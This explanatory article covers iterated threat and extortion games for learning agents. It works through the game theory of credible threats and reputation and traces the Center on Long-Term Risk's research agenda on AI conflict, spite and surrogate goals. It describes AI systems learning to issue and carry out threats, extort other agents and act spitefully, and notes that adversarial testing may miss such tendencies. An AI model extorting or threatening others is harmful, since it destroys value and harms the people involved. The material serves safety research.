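# Iterated threat and extortion games for learning agents

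## What is a threat in game theory, and what would it mean to learn one?

Iterated threat and extortion games are repeated games in which one player can demand something of another and harm them if they refuse. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and game theorists have long used such games to think about blackmail, hostage-taking and nuclear deterrence. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed having learning agents play these games. These agents are programs that start without a strategy and improve by trial and error. Researchers would observe whether the agents come to make threats, carry them out, and resist other agents' threats.

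The proposal responds to a worry about AI systems that act for people or organisations with conflicting aims. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists extortion among the ways cooperation between powerful AI systems could fail disastrously. A successful threat transfers something from one party to the other, but value is destroyed if the threat fails and the threatener carries it out. The target suffers the harm, and the threatener loses something by inflicting it and may also face retaliation or legal action. Neither side wants this outcome, but each can have reasons for the choices that lead to it.

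The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she warns him that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. Her threat is a conditional plan to harm Bob if he refuses and not to harm him if he pays. If she meant to press the button whatever he did, he would have no reason to pay her.

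Extortion, in the ordinary sense, is the use of a threat to obtain a concession that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had been absent. Bob would keep $10,000 if Alice were absent, but he keeps at most $9,000 when she is present. If the baseline is instead the outcome in which Alice presses the button, the payment leaves her $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, so it looks like any other bargain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure. The distinction between them depends on what each party would have done by default, a somewhat vague notion that rival definitions of a threat specify differently.

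### Working backwards through the threat game

Clifton describes a threat game with three steps. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target decides whether to give in. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, and the game ends.

This example uses the payoffs from Clifton's simplified version of the game. If the threatener makes no threat, both players get 0. If the target gives in to a threat, the target gets −5 and the threatener gets 5. If the target refuses and the threatener does the harm, which is called execution, the target gets −10 and the threatener gets −2. The three-step game has one further ending, in which the target refuses and the threatener backs down. For illustration, we assume that both players get 0 here too.

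The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A strategy is a complete plan, including what to do in situations that may never come up. Suppose the threatener plans to threaten and to carry out the threat if the target refuses, and the target plans to give in. The threatener gets 5, the most it can get. The target gets −5, but would get −10 if it refused, because the threatener would carry out the threat. Neither gains by switching alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium.

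This equilibrium depends entirely on what the threatener would do after a refusal, even though no refusal ever happens. Game theorists call this off-path behaviour, meaning what a player would do in situations that do not arise when everyone plays as planned. Carrying out the threat would lower the threatener's own payoff, but the threatener never takes that loss because the target never refuses.

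Working backwards from the end of the game shows that a threat gains the threatener nothing. At the last step, the target has already refused. The threatener gets −2 if it carries out the threat and 0 if it backs down, and it can no longer change the target's choice, so it backs down. One step earlier, a target who can foresee this gets −5 by giving in and 0 by refusing, so it refuses. At the first step, the threatener therefore does equally well by staying silent, and silence would be strictly better if making the threat lowered its payoff even slightly.

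Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a stricter test, subgame perfection, which Econlib dates to 1965. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the threat game, the subgame after a refusal is a single decision by the threatener, who does worse by carrying out the threat, so the equilibrium in which the target pays up fails the test. In *Award ceremony speech*, given when Selten shared the 1994 economics prize, Mäler said that threats of this kind are often empty because carrying them out would be against the threatener's interest.

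A one-shot threat lacks credibility, meaning that the target has no reason to believe the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Clifton concludes that rational agents never carry out threats in a one-shot game, but he lists ways around this. Threateners who meet targets repeatedly can build a reputation for carrying out their threats. Threateners can also commit themselves by removing the option of backing down or by attaching a penalty to it. In the numbers above, if backing down lowered the threatener's payoff by 3, carrying out the threat at −2 would be the better choice at the last step. The target would then face −10 for refusing and −5 for giving in, so it would give in and the threatener would gain.

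A threat may also be credible because of the threatener's temperament. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Subgame perfection implies that the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the responder accepts. But people typically reject unfair splits, even though they lose money by doing so, and Clifton treats this as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game. He suggests that AI systems trained among other agents might pick up similar habits. This was a conjecture in 2020, and experiments with learning agents could test it.

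A threat also doesn't have to be fully credible to work. If the target thinks the threat will be carried out with probability p after a refusal, it expects to lose 10p on average by refusing and 5 by giving in, so it should give in once p exceeds 1/2. This threshold falls as the threatened harm grows relative to the demand. Bob stands to lose $10,000 and Alice asks for only $1,000, so he should send the money if he thinks the chance of her pressing her button is above one in ten.

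### The payoff table, and what it assumes

Clifton also gives a simpler version of the game as a table, with both players choosing at the same time. Each cell lists the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

"Threatens" now means that the threatener commits to carrying out the harm if the target refuses, so it can no longer back down. According to a footnote in the EA Foundation's edition of the agenda, this is an over-simplification, since the table assumes that the threat is credible, which is in doubt in the three-step game.

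Two of the four cells are equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. The target would lose another 5 by refusing, and the threatener would forgo 5 by not threatening. In the other, the threatener does not threaten and the target plans to refuse. The threatener would lose 2 by threatening, and the target would gain nothing by changing its plan. The remaining cells are unstable, because a threatener facing a target that gives in would start to threaten, and a target under a committed threat would stop refusing.

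Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what the threatener expects. Let q be the probability that the target gives in. A threat then brings the threatener, on average,

5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2,

while not threatening brings 0. Threatening pays only if q is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A target that wants to make threats unprofitable therefore has to refuse more than five times in seven.

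The same calculation works for any game with this structure. If the threatener gains d from a concession and loses c by carrying out the threat, the threshold is c/(c + d). For Alice it is 500/1,500, or one third. *Factors of extortion scenarios* then gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, pressing hers costs Alice $2,500 in all, and the threshold rises to 5/7. His counterthreat deters her only if she believes it, so credibility matters for his threat as well as hers.

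The same problem arises even without a counterthreat. In the table, refusing does as well as giving in if there is no threat, and worse by 5 if there is one. The peaceful equilibrium thus rests on a plan that the target would regret carrying out, just as the extortionate equilibrium of the three-step game rests on a plan that the threatener would regret. If a committed threatener moved first and the target saw the commitment before choosing, subgame perfection would rule out refusal and predict a payment, which favours the threatener. The same backward reasoning favours the target when the threatener can still back down.

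Threats are carried out when the players fail to settle on the same equilibrium. Clifton notes that the threatener may play its part in the equilibrium where threats succeed while the target plays its part in the one where nobody threatens. The result is (−10, −2), the worst outcome for both. Better prediction would not obviously prevent this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and never threaten, or the target might foresee a binding commitment and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this case. Since the theory allows more than one outcome, it seems worth asking which one a learning process would reach.

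### How an agent learns to play

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe their subject as the problem of an agent that learns behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. The agent observes something, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's aim as maximising the expected sum of its rewards. If threatening tends to raise that sum, training makes threatening more likely, even if nobody tells the agent what a threat is or why it might want to make one.

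The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes deterministic policies, which return one action for each situation, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action. The q in the payoff table is the simplest kind of stochastic policy, a single probability that training raises or lowers.

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they bring. An agent that explores too little can settle for a poor habit, while one that never stops exploring never benefits from what it has found. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore treat this balance as a central issue of the field. In a threat game, each side also learns most of what it knows about the other through exploration. A target finds out how much it loses by refusing when it refuses, and a threatener can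 find out how much it loses by carrying out a threat only when some target refuses.

Discounting sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Discounting especially affects whether an agent learns to carry out threats, because harming the target lowers the agent's own reward immediately, while any benefit comes later, if the target or someone else becomes more compliant. An agent with γ close to 0 would give that later benefit almost no weight.

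With two learners, each one's reward depends on the other's policy, and both policies keep changing. The simplest kind of agent, a naive learner, ignores this and adjusts to its own rewards as if the other agent were part of a fixed environment. Suppose two naive learners play the game in the payoff table, each starting with a 50% chance of choosing either action. The threatener gets 1.5 on average from threatening and 0 from keeping quiet, so it learns to threaten more. Under threat, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so it learns to give in more. The two should drift towards extortion. If the target instead starts with a probability of giving in of q = 0.2, the threatener loses 0.6 on average by threatening and begins to learn to stop, but every threat it makes in the meantime teaches the target to give in. The outcome may depend on which of them learns faster.

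In the three-step game the drift should go the other way. Each time the target refuses, the threatener does better by backing down than by carrying out the threat, so it learns to back down, and the target learns that refusing is safe. But the threatener learns this only from refusals. If the target learns early to give in, the threatener's last step gets almost no training, and its policy there stays close to whatever it was at the start. The scores would then look the same whether that policy was to carry out the threat or to back down.

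### Issuing, executing and resisting

"Learning to threaten" can therefore refer to quite different achievements, and an experiment can show one of them without the others.

An agent issues a threat when it communicates to a target that it will cause harm if the target refuses its demand. Of these behaviours, this is the easiest to learn from rewards, because a successful threat earns a reward of 5 in the same round. Some agents will issue threats and never carry them out. They do well against targets that give in, and an experiment that records only demands and concessions cannot distinguish them from agents that would carry out their threats.

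Executing a threat is harder to learn, because the agent loses 2 within the round by doing it. It needs some further reason, such as the value of future concessions, a commitment it cannot undo, or a preference for punishing acquired elsewhere in training. An environment built directly on the payoff table carries out every refused threat automatically, so agents in it can learn to issue threats and to give in to them, but they never choose whether to execute one. Execution can also occur without extortion, as when an agent that has demanded nothing retaliates against another's harmful act.

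A target resists when it refuses a demand despite having grounds to expect harm. Refusing leaves the target 5 worse off in that round than complying would if the threatener carries out the threat, and 5 better off if the threatener is bluffing. A target can also resist by making a counterthreat or a commitment in advance. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the United States' public policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands. The government would lose credibility by paying after announcing this policy, which makes its refusal more believable. Refusal alone is little evidence that an agent has learned to resist. A target that has hardly begun training refuses about half the time by chance, and one that has never suffered an executed threat has had no opportunity to learn the consequences of refusing. An experimenter would need to see the agent refuse after it had learned that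 harm follows.

### Threats in words and threats in conduct

People usually think of threats as announcements. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businesswoman, also named Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed such decisions to an AI agent built on a language model, a system trained to produce text. The agent can understand this explicit threat on first reading, before Alice has harmed anyone. (The paper is about surrogate goals, extra goals that draw threats away from what the agent's owner values.) The announcement makes the condition clear, but Alice spends nothing to write it, so it does little to make the threat credible.

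Most agents trained by reinforcement learning alone have no language in which to announce a threat. They move around a grid or choose between two buttons. The three-step game has a move named "threaten", but the name is only for human readers. For the agents, the move gains meaning only if harm regularly follows when the target ignores it.

Without even such a move, a threat has to be implicit. The threatener does harm after the target withholds something and leaves the target alone after getting it, until the target learns the connection. An implicit threat needs a repeated game, since a single round gives the target no pattern to learn from. It also has some credibility from the start, because the target has already been punished by the time it learns how to prevent punishment. But the condition is much harder for an outsider to identify. If the target has not yet complied, a run of attacks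 could come from an extortionist or from an agent that attacks everyone it meets. These two differ only in what they would do once the target complied.

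## Who proposed studying threats between learning agents, and what did they ask?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, proposed the research. In December 2019 it posted a preface to Clifton's agenda explaining that threats against the things altruists value, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI assistance, might be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. Someone who wants leverage over a person who cares about the suffering of others has a reason to threaten to cause such suffering.

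Readers disagreed about how much this should matter to people with other priorities. In a comment under the preface, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that conflict and executed threats were the most plausible route to widespread deliberate suffering, because an AI system indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer. But the reviewer thought that anyone who didn't give suffering overriding weight should work on indifferent systems instead, because they were the more likely danger. Another commenter replied that many plans for safe AI keep a human involved in decisions, so it would matter on almost any moral view whether people believe an AI system's commitments.

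### Why an executed threat is not ordinary defection

When Clifton was writing, researchers had recently begun to train agents in social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but each player may have reason to defect. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clifton's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

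Clifton describes many failures of cooperation as mutual defection, with arms races as a standard case. He also lists extortion and executed threats as a failure of cooperation, because carrying out a threat harms the threatener too. A defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains by defecting, and the other player's loss is a side effect, whereas a threatener who carries out a threat in the one-shot game loses 2 in order to harm the target. A researcher who sees an agent defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore learns little about whether it would accept a loss to hurt someone.

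Cooperation is also harder to define in a threat game. If the target gives in, nobody suffers the threatened harm, but the threatener profits from extortion. A researcher who measured only whether harm was avoided would count this as a success.

The distinction is less clear when both players can make threats. Clifton models this case with Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. Here defecting means committing to carry out a threat unless the other player gives up a prize. If only one player commits, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither commits, both get 0. If both commit, they carry out their threats and get −10 each. This outcome is a case of mutual defection, but the incentives differ from those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who knows the other has committed does better to yield.

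Chicken has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let x be the probability that the other player commits. A player who holds back gets −x on average, and one who commits gets (1 − x) − 10x. These are equal at x = 1/10, so each player commits in one game in ten, and both commit and carry out their threats in about one game in a hundred. That rate may be acceptable when the stakes are low, but perhaps not between powerful AI systems.

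Clifton sketches a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular division of the prize. If both agents name the same division, and it gives each more than it expects from playing Chicken, both should prefer this arrangement and neither carries out its threat. He calls the scheme brittle because it fails if the agents use different standards for choosing the division or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

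### The questions about learners

In Section 5.2 of the agenda, Clifton asks whether multi-agent training, in which agents learn by interacting with one another, will produce human-like bargaining, including "the costly punishment of those perceived to be acting unfairly". An agent that punishes in this way might carry out threats without calculating any future gain. The answer would also help settle whether classical game theory or the study of how humans actually play is the better guide to AI behaviour, and whether such agents could use peaceful methods of bargaining.

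Clifton allows that training may not repeat human evolution. Artificial agents may have partial access to each other's internal workings, which people never had, but they lack signals such as visible anger, which evolved in humans and can make a threat believable. He therefore also asks how interpretable these agents will be, since an agent that others can read may find it easier to make a credible commitment.

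In the same section, Clifton also asks about adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a system misbehave and then train it to behave better in them. He asks whether the default procedures would find "the propensity to make destructive threats" or whether researchers would need specialised techniques, and he leaves the question open. The default procedures might fall short because, if a threatener's targets always pay, the search would find no harm carried out unless it supplied a target that refuses.

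In section 6.1, Clifton imagines a sequence of games in which players get repeated chances to bind themselves with a credible commitment device, and asks how quickly they do so and how the others react. He also asks what players do if they can commit to bargaining instead of carrying out a threat when their demands aren't met. For comparison, he cites an experiment by Kai Quek in which people went to war much more often when commitments were unenforceable.

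This part of the agenda is about how people deal with AI systems, so applying the question to pairs of learning agents is an extension, though an easy one. An experimenter could count the rounds before an agent first commits to a threat, then observe whether its counterpart yields or makes its own commitment. Clifton proposed adapting existing laboratory games to pairs of humans and AI systems, and was particularly interested in games about threats.

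However, Clifton does not specify an iterated threat game in the main text or the footnotes. The agenda contains the one-shot game and its payoff table, and its other sections approach threats in other ways. He suggests historical case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and protection rackets, which might record what threateners lost and gained. He asks whether a threatener would target an AI delegate's own objectives or what its human overseer ultimately values, and thinks threats against the overseer's values might be much worse. In the section on decision theory, he notes earlier work in which agents that follow certain decision theories are vulnerable to blackmail.

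The closest he comes to a repeated game for learners is a framework for enforcing cooperation. Two agents first agree on a measure of joint welfare. One candidate is the Nash product,

(V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂),

where V is what each agent expects to get and d is what it would get without an agreement. The agents adopt the policies that maximise this product. If one detects that the other has departed from its policy, it switches to a punishment policy, which at its harshest holds the other's reward as low as it can.

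This kind of punishment is also a threat, because harm follows if the other agent stops cooperating. It isn't extortion as long as the agreement leaves both agents better off than they would be alone. Clifton calls the version that never ends "an extremely dangerous strategy" and suggests training milder ones. He names existing social dilemmas as test environments, including a game of conflict over scarce resources. A researcher who wanted to study extortion in 2020 would still have had to decide how often the players meet, what each can observe, and how much the threatener loses by carrying out each threat.

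Clifton also warned that the research might backfire, because a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more likely and more effective. He added that naive use of idealised models of rationality can do harm, citing an argument that this happened in Cold War strategy. The warning about threats applies directly to experiments with learning agents. An agent that extorts another in a payoff-table game is harmless in itself, but a training method that reliably produced credible threateners might also work on more capable systems. Clifton proposed studying the dangers of the research as part of the research, but he gave no rule for deciding which experiments not to run.

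### From threats to incompatible commitments

In its 2021 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk placed threats within a wider account of conflict. Agents might fight because they misjudge each other's resolve, cannot commit to a settlement, or punish a defection that never happened. They might also make incompatible commitments or want to harm one another. The organisation thought that all of these causes except the wish to harm could lead to catastrophe even between systems that served their owners faithfully.

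Its recent work focused on incompatible commitments and differing beliefs about resolve. Either can lead the threatener to carry out the threat, for example when the target mistakes a real threat for a bluff.

The update also reported an experimental result from Stastny and colleagues. They argued that the social dilemmas researchers had been using were too easy in one respect, because each had a single obvious cooperative outcome. Real disputes often have several, and the parties disagree about which to choose. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, for example, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

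The researchers trained agents with LOLA, an opponent-shaping method in which each agent accounts for how its actions change what the other learns. They then compared self-play, which pairs agents from the same training run, with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. Cross-play often left both agents worse off than another available outcome would have in the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, but not in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents from one run can settle on Bach and those from another on Stravinsky, and neither pair has learned how to play against an agent that settled differently.

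This experiment's method seems well suited to studying threats, although the experiment did not involve any. Two agents trained together may settle on either equilibrium of the threat game, and the threatener never has to do any harm in either one. But if a threatener from a run where targets paid meets a target from a run where targets refused, the likely result is the worst cell of the table. Evaluating agents only in self-play could therefore make a population look much safer than it is.

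The organisation had also started a repository of learning algorithms and environments to encourage this sort of research. The update discusses social dilemmas and coordination problems but does not mention a threat environment. The repository was still the closest the programme had come to building the infrastructure that the 2020 questions required.

The organisation's update returned to both of Clifton's questions about multi-agent training in some form. The organisation now planned adversarial training to find failures of cooperation, which suggests that it did not expect the default procedures to be enough. It was also studying how agents could come to value harming others for its own sake. Evolutionary research offered several explanations. Punishing others may benefit an agent so regularly that the agent comes to value it, or a reputation for spite may show that an agent will accept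 losses to win a dispute. Harming others can also improve an agent's relative position or benefit its group. The organisation thought that some training regimes might create similar pressures, especially those in which agents continually adapt to one another. The update did not return to the question of how quickly players commit.

### Measuring tendencies in language models

By 2024 the organisation had turned to language models. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed identifying properties that make an AI system more likely to start or escalate catastrophic conflict, then developing ways to measure them. These properties included a tendency to make large threats in conflicts with other agents, punitiveness, which Taylor defines as a tendency to inflict disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers, and spite, a preference for frustrating what other agents want. Vengefulness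 is spite towards those the system believes have wronged it.

In the 2020 threat game, whether an agent threatens depends on what it expects the target to do. Taylor instead looked for tendencies that a single model shows across many situations. These are much easier to test, since a researcher can present a model with scenarios and needs no second learner. But the researcher cannot tell from the model's answers whether threats would spread or die out once its counterparts had learned to respond.

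Taylor wanted researchers to check whether different tests for the same property agree, whether small changes of wording alter the result, and whether a test detects spite where there is none. Punitiveness is particularly hard to measure because it has to be separated from the useful enforcement of norms and from deterrence. Taylor also asked under what conditions training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. The 2020 agenda doesn't ask this. The question matters for any attempt to train agents that refuse threats, because a target that learns to retaliate against extortionists might also retaliate in disputes where nobody is extorting it.

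One project already under way trained models to behave spitefully in simple scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and tested whether they also behaved spitefully in other settings. The programme thus still used game theory, but now as a source of training examples and test cases.

Taylor was fairly uncertain whether methods developed on current models would transfer to more powerful ones, and put more weight on the skills researchers would gain from the work. The Center on Long-Term Risk now labels the measurement agenda "Superseded" on its *Research* page, but describes Clifton's agenda as still influential, especially on the Center's bargaining work.

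### Personas and safer bargaining

The organisation changed direction again in *2025 Plans*, where Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote that most research effort would go into an "externally legible" empirical agenda with language models. They hoped to build a reputation in one area and work with the leading AI companies, because many technical measures against extreme suffering would have to be implemented through those companies and the wider safety community.

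The Center on Long-Term Risk considered several subjects for this agenda. One was how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations, which would have stayed close to the original questions about threats. Another was personas, the characters or bundles of related traits that a model can display. The organisation said it would choose based on tractability, fit with its team and opportunities for outside collaboration.

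The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to study personas, and its *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives uncertainty about the future as a reason. Researchers cannot examine the systems they are worried about, and no single path to catastrophe stands out, so they prefer work that could be useful in many scenarios. The organisation's *A Case for Model Persona Research* adds that personas seem an especially tractable way to influence how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. These are reasons for studying character in general, and they do not show that threats between learners matter less than the organisation believed in 2019.

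The persona work still covers spite and punitiveness, and adds sadism. It leaves out most of the strategic structure, including the demand, the target's choice and the threatener's decision after a refusal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), this stream has recently narrowed to malevolent personas. A malevolent agent may do harm without making a demand. Research on personas could also miss agents that have no malice but make threats because they benefit from doing so.

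Work on bargaining continued separately in research on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes these as changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. More formally, let p be the agents' original strategies and f a rule that modifies them. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some specified set, no agent does worse under f(p) than under p.

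In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under the modified strategies, both agents make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to take over by ordinary means and neither triggers the device, so the conflict is less destructive.

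Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats, by giving threateners something harmless to attack. Clifton had already put numbers on this in 2020. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal costs the threatener 1.9 instead of 2, and costs the target's principal nothing instead of 10. If the target gives in with probability q to either threat, the threatener's average payoff is

5q − 1.9(1 − q)

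from threatening the surrogate goal. That is 0.1(1 − q) more than it gets from threatening the real one. The change also makes threats slightly more attractive overall, since they now pay once q exceeds 27.5 per cent, where the earlier threshold was 28.6.

The calculation holds only if q is the same for both threats, a condition DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. With these numbers, the surrogate's advantage at q = 1/2 is only 0.05, and it disappears if the target is even one percentage point less likely to give in to the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni suggests making the surrogate easier to threaten when the threatener is unsure how the target will respond. Measuring how targets respond to threats, which was part of the original research programme, is still necessary. How an agent learns to make threats matters less here, because the method aims to limit the damage from threats that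 agents would make anyway.

DiGiovanni keeps the empirical work in this stream narrow. The aim is to find cases where current models make clear mistakes, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between language-model agents, some of them in existing environments. DiGiovanni avoids trying to change bargaining behaviour more broadly, partly because an intervention could have large and harmful side effects. Clifton gave a similar warning in 2020, which DiGiovanni applies to the choice of experiments.

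The Center on Long-Term Risk says its very limited capacity is holding back the bargaining stream. None of the projects it described in mid-2026 trains agents against each other in a repeated threat game, so Clifton's questions about what such agents would learn remain open within the programme that raised them. Game theorists and other machine-learning researchers have worked on parts of them.

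## When does repetition make a threat worth carrying out or resisting?

Game theorists have mainly studied credibility, which a one-shot threat lacks. Repetition affects whether a threat is worth carrying out or resisting, because what a player does in one round is evidence about what it will do in the next. The payoffs in Clifton's threat game show how patient the players must be for this to matter.

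### How much one execution or one refusal is worth

Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round. As before, a concession gives the target −5 and the threatener 5, and an executed threat gives the target −10 and the threatener −2. We again assume that backing down gives both 0. The discount factor γ sets how much later rounds count, and can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.

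The target has just refused. Suppose that carrying out the threat once would make the target pay in every later round, and that backing down once would end all payments. Execution is then worth

−2 + 5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = −2 + 5γ/(1 − γ)

to the threatener, and backing down is worth 0. Execution pays if 5γ/(1 − γ) is at least 2, which means that γ must be at least 2/7. This is the same number as the threshold for q in the one-shot payoff table, because the threatener is again weighing a gain of 5 against a loss of 2. Even a threatener that values the next round at a third of the present one is patient enough.

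The target can make a similar calculation. Suppose that if the target refuses once, the threatener carries out this threat but makes no more, and that if the target pays now, it will pay in every round. The target loses 10 once by refusing and a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ) by paying forever, so refusing is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more.

The target needs more patience when the threatened harm is large compared with the demand. In the example of Alice's button, if Bob received a new $10,000 every round, he would need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to prefer losing it once to paying $1,000 every time. Alice would need a discount factor of only 1/3 to prefer pressing the button to backing down.

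In Clifton's game, both players have a reason to hold out once γ reaches 1/2. The threatener expects that carrying out the threat once will end the target's resistance, while the target expects that refusing once will end the threats. These expectations cannot both be correct. If both players act on them, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, leaving the target with −10 and the threatener with −2. They may then do the same in the next round, because neither can recover its losses and each faces the same choice again. Each has a reason to stop only if its expectations of the other change.

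Either side can have reason to keep fighting even if it expects only a small chance of winning. At γ = 0.9, a payment of 5 in every later round is worth 45 today. A threatener that loses 2 by executing therefore breaks even with a 4.4 per cent chance of making the target pay from then on. A target that loses an extra 5 by refusing breaks even with an 11 per cent chance of ending the threats. Over ten rounds of fighting, the target would lose 100 and the threatener 20, before discounting.

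These figures leave out any other dealings between the players. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible but also rules out future trade with the target. If the threatener would otherwise have earned 5 a round from trade, carrying out the threat could never leave it better off, because the lost trade would cancel the gain. According to the essay, such effects on a threatener's standing are probably bad for it in most cases, but this is far from certain. A target who gives in may also attract other extortionists, and so lose more than the sum demanded.

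### Why a known last round undoes the threat

If both players know that they will meet exactly ten times, backward reasoning applies again. In the tenth round, carrying out the threat cannot affect later play, so the threatener backs down and the target refuses. In the ninth, both know what will happen in the tenth, so carrying out the threat would again gain the threatener nothing. The same reasoning rules out a credible threat in every earlier round.

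Reinhard Selten, who devised subgame perfection, found this result in a game where a chain-store monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. If a competitor enters, the monopolist decides whether to start a price war that would hurt them both. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights. Yet Selten thought it plausible that fighting the first few entrants would deter the rest, and he called this conflict the chain-store paradox (Trockel, 1986).

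The game is very close to Clifton's. This table uses the payoffs from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

| Chain-store game | Entrant, monopolist | Threat game | Target, threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, a | Target gives in | −5, 5 |
| Monopolist accepts entry | b, 0 | Threatener backs down | 0, 0 |
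| Monopolist fights | b − 1, −1 | Threatener executes | −10, −2 |

If a is 5/2 and b is 1/2, the two games differ only in their units. Doubling the monopolist's payoffs gives the threatener's payoffs, and multiplying the entrant's by 10 and subtracting 5 gives the target's. This rescaling doesn't change any player's preferences, so Kreps and Wilson's results also hold for the threat game, provided the threatener makes its demand in every round.

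If an experimenter runs ten rounds and shows the agents the round number, agents who reason backwards from the last round would neither carry out threats nor give in to them. If threats succeed anyway, the agents either aren't reasoning this way or are unsure about each other.

### How a small doubt restores it

Kreps and Wilson kept the known last round but made the entrants slightly unsure whether the monopolist was "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to accepting entry. In the threat game, a strong threatener would rather carry out a refused threat than back down, while a weak one has the usual payoffs and loses 2 by carrying it out.

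In a repeated game, a weak threatener can gain by behaving like a strong one. Carrying out a threat leaves the target unsure whether the threatener is weak or strong, but if the threatener ever backs down, the target concludes that it is weak, and its threats stop working for the rest of the game.

With n rounds left, including the current one, the target pays if it thinks the probability that the threatener is strong is greater than (1/2)ⁿ. A probability of one in a thousand is therefore enough to make it pay whenever more than ten rounds remain. With that probability, the target pays in at least the first 90 rounds of a 100-round game. A weak threatener would carry out its threat if the target refused during those rounds, but it never has to.

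Towards the end, the weak threatener begins to mix its responses. Suppose the target thinks there is a one in ten chance that the threatener is strong, and three rounds remain. In equilibrium, a weak threatener carries out a refused threat one time in three. The target expects execution with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4.

This is below one half, the point at which paying becomes worthwhile, so the target refuses. If the threatener then executes, the target raises its estimate of the probability that the threatener is strong to 0.1/0.4, or one in four. With two rounds left, the threshold is also one in four, so refusing and paying are equally good for the target.

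As the game gets longer, a weak threatener's average payoff approaches 5 a round if there is any doubt that it is weak, and stays at 0 if there is none. Kreps and Wilson also considered a monopolist that discounts the future. It gives up at the first entry if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is 2/7 with these payoffs, the same threshold as for the threatener in the endless game.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly concluded that fighting early entrants can be rational even though each fight loses money, because the resulting reputation deters others. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that even less doubt can be enough. Every target may know that the threatener is weak, but if each is unsure whether the others know it, the threatener may still carry out the threat to impress the others. The backward argument works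 only if the threatener's weakness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

It may therefore be enough for targets to think that a threatener might have a device that penalizes backing down, even if it has none. This is worrying, but it also means that the result depends heavily on which doubt the theorist assumes. Kreps and Wilson admit that reputations in their model are unusually easy to destroy, which makes them more valuable. They also suspect that a clever choice of the initial doubt could produce almost any outcome, and game theory gives no guidance on choosing it. With learning agents, the doubt would have to come from training, perhaps from a population in which a few opponents always carry out their threats.

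### When the target also has a reputation

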